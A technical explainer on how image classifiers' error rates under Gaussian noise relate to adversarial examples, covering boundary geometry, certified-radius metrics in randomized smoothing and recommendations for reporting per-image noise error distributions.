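Setting the right side to one half gives the version that Ford and colleagues use. If p is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the same expression as before. The median distance equals this limit when the boundary is flat.

At an error rate of 1% and a sigma of 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. So almost every noisy copy that the network labels correctly has an adversarial example within 0.5.

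The inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy is from the nearest error, but not how far the clean image is. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be correct everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At a sigma of 0.1, 1% of the noisy copies would land beyond 5.71 and be misclassified. The median noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, so it would be only 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires. The clean image would be 5.71 from its nearest error, about 25 times the distance that the linear formula gives. Without some assumption about the boundary, a 1% error rate guarantees only that there is an error within about 5.71 of the clean image.

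To see how close real networks come to the limit, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD and recorded the median distance to the errors it found. All five networks were close to the limit. If PGD found nearly the closest errors, these networks are about as robust around noisy images as their error rates allow, and the errors can move further away only if the error rates fall. This conclusion depends on how good PGD is, because a weaker attack would find more distant errors.

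### Curved boundaries

The formula's accuracy for the clean image depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary bends around the image, noise crosses it more often than it would cross a flat boundary at the same distance, so the formula underestimates the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary bends away from the image, noise crosses it less often and the formula overestimates the distance.

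Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much curvature in the boundary is tolerable. For a flat boundary and an image with D pixel values, they prove that a perturbation in a random direction has to be roughly √D times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. For an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen set of m directions, they show that the factor falls to √(D/m). If m is 1% of D, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, which may still be too small to see.

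Both results extend to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, but the experiment always used at least 1% of the directions, which is about 31 for CIFAR-10. The proof for a single random direction needs a much flatter boundary, with a radius of curvature more than 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error. Nobody has shown that real networks meet this condition, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so the prediction could hold without it.

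Later measurements explain why the linear formula works as well as it does. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that the boundary near natural images is almost flat in the large majority of directions and strongly curved in a few, and that different images share these curved directions. Random noise spreads over all directions, so most of it falls in those where the boundary is almost flat.

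Unlike random noise, an attack seeks out special directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundary curvature in CIFAR-10 networks and found much more of it in directions chosen by an attack than in random ones. At every boundary point they examined, the surface bent one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. They also found nearby boundaries in 50 directions at right angles to one another. Ten classes with flat boundaries could account for at most nine such directions around an image, so the half-space picture cannot be literally correct. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

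The clearest exception is an adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested. The network, which seems to apply a threshold to the pixel values, resists small changes but not noise, so an estimate based on its error rate in noise would place its nearest errors closer than they are. The defence also limits the largest change to any one pixel, while the formula uses straight-line distance.

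### Images that survive thousands of random perturbations

A different objection is based on the observation that images with an adversarial example nearby often withstand much larger random perturbations. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each correctly classified test image, they moved along the gradient until the network's prediction changed and recorded how far they had moved. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that distance, and repeated the last test on ImageNet with two standard networks.

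| Test images | Images with a successful attack | Of those, images with any error at 2 times the length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs (median) | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues call this the paradox of apparent stability and conclude that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples, which is true at these lengths. The results are consistent with the distance formula, which gives a 1% error rate when the noise is about 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest error on CIFAR-10, and about 167 times as long for ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide. Noise only ten times as long as that distance should almost never cause an error.

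In fact, the CIFAR-10 networks failed more often than a flat boundary allows. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius R, a random perturbation crosses a boundary at distance d with a probability of at most

½ × (1 − d²/R²)^(D/2)

With R equal to 10d and 3,072 pixel values, a flat boundary would give an error rate of about one in ten million. The chance of any error in 2,000 draws would then be at most 0.02%, yet 40.6% of the images had one. The attack may explain part of this gap, because it tried only one direction per image and so gave only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If it overestimated every distance by about 60%, a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed share. Boundaries that bend around the images would also raise the share.

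The two papers also differ in what they hold fixed as images get larger. Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the perturbation, so the change to each pixel shrinks and the probability of an error falls exponentially with the number of pixels. Ford and colleagues fix sigma, so the length grows with image size and the probability of an error stays the same. A fixed sigma is more natural for judging ordinary noise, because a camera sensor adds noise to each pixel, but a fixed length is a fairer comparison with an attacker who can change the image only by a limited total amount.

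### Do noise errors explain adversarial examples?

Even an exact distance formula would not explain why networks make errors in noise at all. Gilmer accepts this, and asks why models fail on images unlike their training data instead of why adversarial examples exist. On this view, defending against only the nearest error is a poor goal.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) lists three other explanations. One is that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes add up when a network sums over thousands of pixels. Another is that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label, and attacks alter these patterns. The third is that attacks push images away from the kind of data the network trained on. None of these rules out the noise account, because each could also explain errors in noise.

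To compare explanations, the researchers generated drawings of curves and trained a network to say whether each curve crosses itself. A computer can work out the correct answer for any drawing, so the labels contain no mistakes and the supply of training images is unlimited. After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75% accurate. An attack with a length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut this to 12.86%. When the attack could only change the shape of the curve, and so always produced another valid drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

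Training on Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, a similar effect to restricting the attack. Most of the remaining errors were on drawings that people also find difficult. This supports a close connection between the two kinds of error, but it fits the third explanation equally well, since training on noisy images teaches the network about pictures just outside the original data.

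High accuracy on clean images does not guarantee that the nearest error is far away. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) found errors close to most points of a simple synthetic dataset, even when the network misclassified fewer than one point in ten million.

Experiments on photographs have produced conflicting results about whether training on noise helps classifiers resist attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it helps moderately, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in the share of CIFAR-10 images open to attack, and a large loss of accuracy. Some of the difference probably comes from how Sutton and colleagues measured resistance. They count an image as open to attack if any perturbation up to a length of 5 succeeds, so training that moved the nearest error from a distance of 0.3 to 1 would not change the count. Their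 strongest training noise was also severe, shifting each pixel value by up to 1, the full range from black to white.

More recent evidence favors a connection. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) added noise to a network's internal signals, patterned on how those signals vary when the input changes. Patterns from images with Gaussian noise protected against attacks about as well as patterns from adversarial examples, though slightly less well against some small attacks. Patterns from other natural changes to the image gave less protection.

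Theory also supports treating the two problems separately. For a simple linear regression model, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the performance lost by resisting random perturbations disappears as the number of inputs grows, while the loss from resisting adversarial perturbations does not. A method that makes a model reliable under random noise could therefore leave it vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

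The connection is still useful for checking claimed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods that had seemed to stop attacks but had only hidden the gradient that attacks follow. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence appears to move the nearest error much further away but the noise error rates for the same images don't change, the most likely explanation is that the attack failed to find the errors, though the MNIST network shows that this isn't certain.

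## Choosing which summary numbers to report

The noise error rates of 10,000 images do not fit in a results table, so papers condense them into a few numbers. Each number leaves something out, so a good selection includes others that capture what it misses.

| Summary | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average noise error rate | Errors per trial over the whole test set | Whether many images or only a few cause the errors |
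| Quantile accuracy | Share of images within a tolerance | How far each image is from the tolerance |
| Share of errors from the worst 1% or 10% of images | How concentrated the errors are | How many errors there are |
| Cumulative error curve | Share of images at or above every threshold | Which images fail |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images fail 2% of the time and the rest never fail. Quantile accuracy at a tolerance of 1% is then 99%. It is still 99% if those 100 images always fail, although there are 50 times as many errors. Quantile accuracy can also change a lot when error rates barely change. If every image's error rate falls from 1.01% to 0.99%, quantile accuracy at 1% jumps from 0% to 100%. Reporting several tolerances, such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, reduces both problems.

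The share of errors that comes from the worst images can rise even when a classifier improves. Suppose retraining lowers the error rate of each of 9,900 images from 1% to 0.1% and leaves the other 100 at 1%. No image gets worse, but the share of errors from the worst 1% of images rises from 1% to 9%. The tester can avoid implying that those images got worse by also reporting the average error rate of the worst 1%, which stays at 1%.

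*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) argues for reporting only the average. Its "tower robustness" is the probability that the classifier correctly labels a random image after a random perturbation, which equals one minus the average noise error rate. Mu and Lim object that a tolerance is an extra setting that has to be justified, and that a developer can inflate a score by choosing a looser one. They also prove that if a share P of images has an error rate no higher than the tolerance κ, average accuracy in noise is between (1 − κ)P and 1 − κ(1 − P), apart from sampling error. For Robey and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, P is 86.35% at a tolerance of 10%, which puts average accuracy between 77.7% and 98.6%. The measured value was 91.31%. These limits are too wide for either P or the average to replace the other. Mu and Lim's objections are a good reason to fix the tolerances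 before testing, but not to drop them.

### Worst noise or worst images

"Worst-case performance" can refer to the worst noise draws for one image or to the worst images in the test set. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, can describe either. It is the average of the worst outcomes, so at a level of 95% it is the average of the worst 5%. For an outcome Z and a level β, it equals:

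CVaR = minimum over a of [ a + (average of max(Z − a, 0)) / (1 − β) ]

At a level of zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as the level approaches 100%, the result approaches the worst possible outcome. Robey and colleagues use the formula in training because a computer can minimize it gradually, which is much harder with a strict cutoff.

One paper applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the noise draws. For each image, CVaR is the average loss (the penalty that the network learns to reduce) over the worst 5% of draws. The paper then averages CVaR over all images. The network trained with the paper's method had the lowest average on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST.

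The difference between the two tails is easiest to see if each error counts as 1 and each correct label as 0. An image with noise error rate p_i then has a CVaR of p_i/0.05, capped at 1. The table applies this to the even and concentrated test sets, which both have an average error rate of 1%.

| Calculation | Even test set | Concentrated test set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% of noise draws for each image, then the average over images | 20% | 1% |
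| Average over noise draws for each image, then the worst 5% of images | 1% | 20% |
| Worst 5% of all trials together | 20% | 20% |

Robey and colleagues' order of calculation gives the even set the worse score. It helps show whether many images fail occasionally, but a tester looking for a small group of fragile images needs the second row. The third row depends only on the average.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) average the error over the test set, then find a level that this average stays below in 95% of noise draws. In a large test set, averaging first removes most of the variation between draws. If the measure counted wrong labels, this level would be about 117 errors per pass for the even set and exactly 100 for the concentrated set. Their "robustness curves" show how error grows with sigma, so they are not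 cumulative error curves.

### The case against average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing often reports the average certified radius (ACR), the mean of the guaranteed radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) over the test set, counting images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten used a customized model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR alone and did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius.

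Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an unlimited ACR. Suppose a classifier answers "frog" for every picture, and one image in ten is a frog. Its p_A is exactly 1 for each frog, so the radius depends only on how many draws the tester makes. With n draws and a permitted failure probability of α:

ACR = (σ/10) × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

The constant classifier's score grows without limit as the number of draws per image, n, increases, but very slowly. With the usual 100,000 draws and an α of 0.1%, it is only 0.38σ. At a σ of 1.0, the constant classifier would need about 150 million draws per image to reach 0.534, the score of a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary Gaussian training at 100,000 draws.

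With two equally common classes, the problem appears at practical numbers of draws. Using a sigma of 1.0, Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is always right on half the images and always wrong on the rest, with one that has a p_A of 0.9 on every image.

| Draws per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A of 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
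| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Which classifier scores higher changes twice as the number of draws increases, and above 200 draws it is always the constant classifier. At 100,000 draws, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the other about 1.3. Yet the constant classifier has an average noise error rate of 50%, compared with 10% for the other, whose smoothed version labels every image correctly.

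This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply as p_A approaches 1. Increasing p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as increasing it from 0 to 0.76, even though the first change prevents only 9 errors per 1,000 noisy copies and the second prevents 760. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing to the radius, because the smoothed label is still wrong.

Newer training methods also favor easy images. Compared with Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 at a sigma of 0.5, CAT-RS (2023) raises ACR from 0.562 to 0.757 and lowers the share of images with a noise error rate above 2.3% from 76.3% to 61.5%. But it also raises the share with a rate above 50% from 31.3% to 37.7%. All five newer methods that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 get more images wrong than Gaussian training at every sigma.

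They also measured how strongly each training image changes the network's weights. In Gaussian training, images with p_A below 0.5 had more than twice the effect of the others. With CAT-RS, the easier images had about four times the effect of the harder ones.

#### Discarding the hard images

Sun and colleagues tested whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise ACR. Partway through Gaussian training, they dropped every training image with a p_A below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on sigma.

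| Sigma | Training images dropped | ACR before and after | Test images correct before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.486, 0.515 | 81.3%, 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 0.534, 0.665 | 51.5%, 46.8% |

At the higher sigma, the score rose by a quarter, but the smoothed classifier got more images wrong. Discarding images did almost no harm at the lower sigma. Sun and colleagues then made two more changes: showing the easiest images more often and training on noise chosen to cause errors. At a sigma of 1.0, this raised ACR to 0.844, above the previous best of 0.815, but only 42.0% of test images were classified correctly. At lower sigmas, the new scores were only 0.002 and 0.003 above the previous bests, close to the variation between training runs.

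These experiments show that a classifier can achieve a higher ACR by sacrificing accuracy on hard images. They do not prove that ACR caused researchers to design methods this way, since anyone aiming for large guaranteed radii might also accept lower accuracy on hard images. Sun and colleagues accept that the newer methods bring real progress at large radii.

#### Publishing the distribution of p_A

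Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with the distribution of p_A, measured with about 100,000 draws per image. If p_A means the probability of the correct label, this distribution is the cumulative error curve with the horizontal axis reversed. Readers can use it to calculate certified accuracy for any number of draws without running the network again. For example, their network has a certified accuracy of 36.5% at a radius of 0.5 and a sigma of 1.0. They calculate that it would be 31.6% with only 100 draws and 99% confidence.

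Publishing the distribution takes almost no extra work, because calculating ACR already requires p_A for every image. Measuring p_A takes a lot of computation, so *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the label probabilities instead. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calculates ACR from the distribution of p_A, and notes that this distribution does not seem to match any well-known family. A tester therefore cannot replace the curve with a standard formula and two or three fitted parameters.

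### Comparing two curves

If classifier A's cumulative error curve is never above classifier B's, A has at most as many fragile images as B at every threshold. Its average error rate is also no higher, because the area under its curve is no larger. The same is true of the average of any quantity that rises with an image's error rate, such as the chance that a majority vote fails. But A may still be worse on some individual images, and its errors may be more concentrated.

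Sun and colleagues apply this rule to p_A, for which higher curves are better, but consider only values of at least 0.5. By this rule, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, another newer method, at sigmas of 0.5 and 1.0. No newer method beats Gaussian training across this whole range, because Gaussian training has the highest curve for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65.

If two networks' curves cross, reporting where they cross is more useful than saying which network is better. For example, the curves for Robey and colleagues' ordinary and PGD networks cross between thresholds of 1% and 5%.

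A small gap between two classifiers may be due to chance. To check, the tester can count the images whose error rates exceed the threshold for only one of them. If there are 150 such images for A and 120 for B, the difference is 30 with a standard error of about √270, or 16, which is weak evidence that B is better.

Clean errors, which are images that a network mislabels without noise, can reverse the comparison. PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves them out. The table also estimates the results for all images by counting each clean error as above the threshold.

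| Noise error rate | Ordinary, correct without noise | PGD, correct without noise | Ordinary, all images | PGD, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10.2% | 2.0% | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Above 5% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 17.2% |
| Above 10% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 17.0% |

The PGD network is better at all three thresholds if clean errors are left out, and worse at all three if they are included. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise "for free", though they list lower clean accuracy as a separate cost. They defend leaving out clean errors by arguing that a stable wrong answer is not real robustness. That is a good argument against measuring changes from the clean prediction, but a stable wrong answer already counts as a failure when errors are measured against the true label.

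### What recent measures average over

Most measures from 2025 and 2026 still average over images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, report that their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is 95.53% robust at a noise scale of 0.1, although its accuracy without noise is only 82.44%, so the average seems to leave out images the model misclassifies without noise. Multiplying the two figures gives an accuracy in noise of roughly 78.8% for the whole test set. CLP, a competing method, has a slightly lower published score of 95.37%, but the same calculation gives it a higher accuracy of 79.4%.

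The training method gives slightly less weight to images with a high loss, partly to limit the influence of wrong labels. An average cannot show whether this raises the error rates on the hardest images.

Wang and colleagues calculate a score for the most harmful noise distribution, which makes it conservative about the noise. But the score is also an average over images, so it can hide a small group of fragile ones.

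| Work | Calculation for each image or noise draw | Final step | Main published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, PRBench | Error rate from 100 draws per image | Average, or share within a tolerance, over images correct without noise | Totals for 229 networks |
| Sun and colleagues | p_A from 100,000 draws per image | Share of images at each p_A | Distribution of p_A, with data online |
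| Mu and Lim | Test of whether each image is within a tolerance | Limits on the average over all images | Two limits per network |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy under the most harmful noise distribution | Average over images | One score per network |
| Levene and Harris | Average over the test set for each noise draw | 95% limit over noise draws | One value per noise strength |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* | Accuracy over noise draws | Average over images, apparently without clean errors | One average per network and noise strength |

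Only Sun and colleagues publish a whole distribution, and it does not identify the images. To learn which images are fragile, a reader would have to repeat the tests. PRBench's public code makes this easier.

### An example report for an imaginary classifier

Suppose a tester examines a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without noise. The report begins with the conditions:

- Gaussian noise with a sigma of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, followed by clipping, then normalization
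- all 10,000 test images, with 10,000 independent draws per image
- errors measured against the true label, with 500 clean errors
- half of the draws used to rank the images and the other half to measure the worst groups

The results appear with and without the clean errors:

| Result | All 10,000 images | 9,500 images correct without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average noise error rate | 7.1% | 3.4% |
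| Images above 0.1% | 44% | 41% |
| Images above 1% | 24% | 20% |
| Images above 10% | 12% | 7.4% |
| Images above 50% | 6% | 1.9% |
| Average error rate of the worst 1% | 100% | 88% |
| Share of errors from the worst 1% | 14% | 26% |
| Average error rate of the worst 10% | 62% | 30% |
| Share of errors from the worst 10% | 88% | 88% |

According to the report, 3,700 images had no errors, so each probably has an error rate below 0.03%. The average error rate is 7.1%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 percentage points if the test images are a random sample from a wider population. The intraclass correlation is 0.66.

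A tenth of the images account for most of the errors, but 44% of the images fail more than once in a thousand draws. Reporting only one of these figures would give readers the wrong impression. The 500 images misclassified without noise account for 55% of all errors under noise. Among the other images, 1.9% (about 180) fail more than half the time, so they are the best ones to inspect for problems caused by noise. For a user who needs an error rate of at most 1% on each image, 76% of the images are acceptable.

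The tester also publishes the cumulative curve, plotted on a logarithmic axis, and a file with one row per image. Each row gives the image number, the true label, the clean prediction, the number of draws and how often each wrong label appeared. The file is small, and readers can use it to apply their own tolerances, leave out mislabeled images or compare the classifier with another classifier, image by image.
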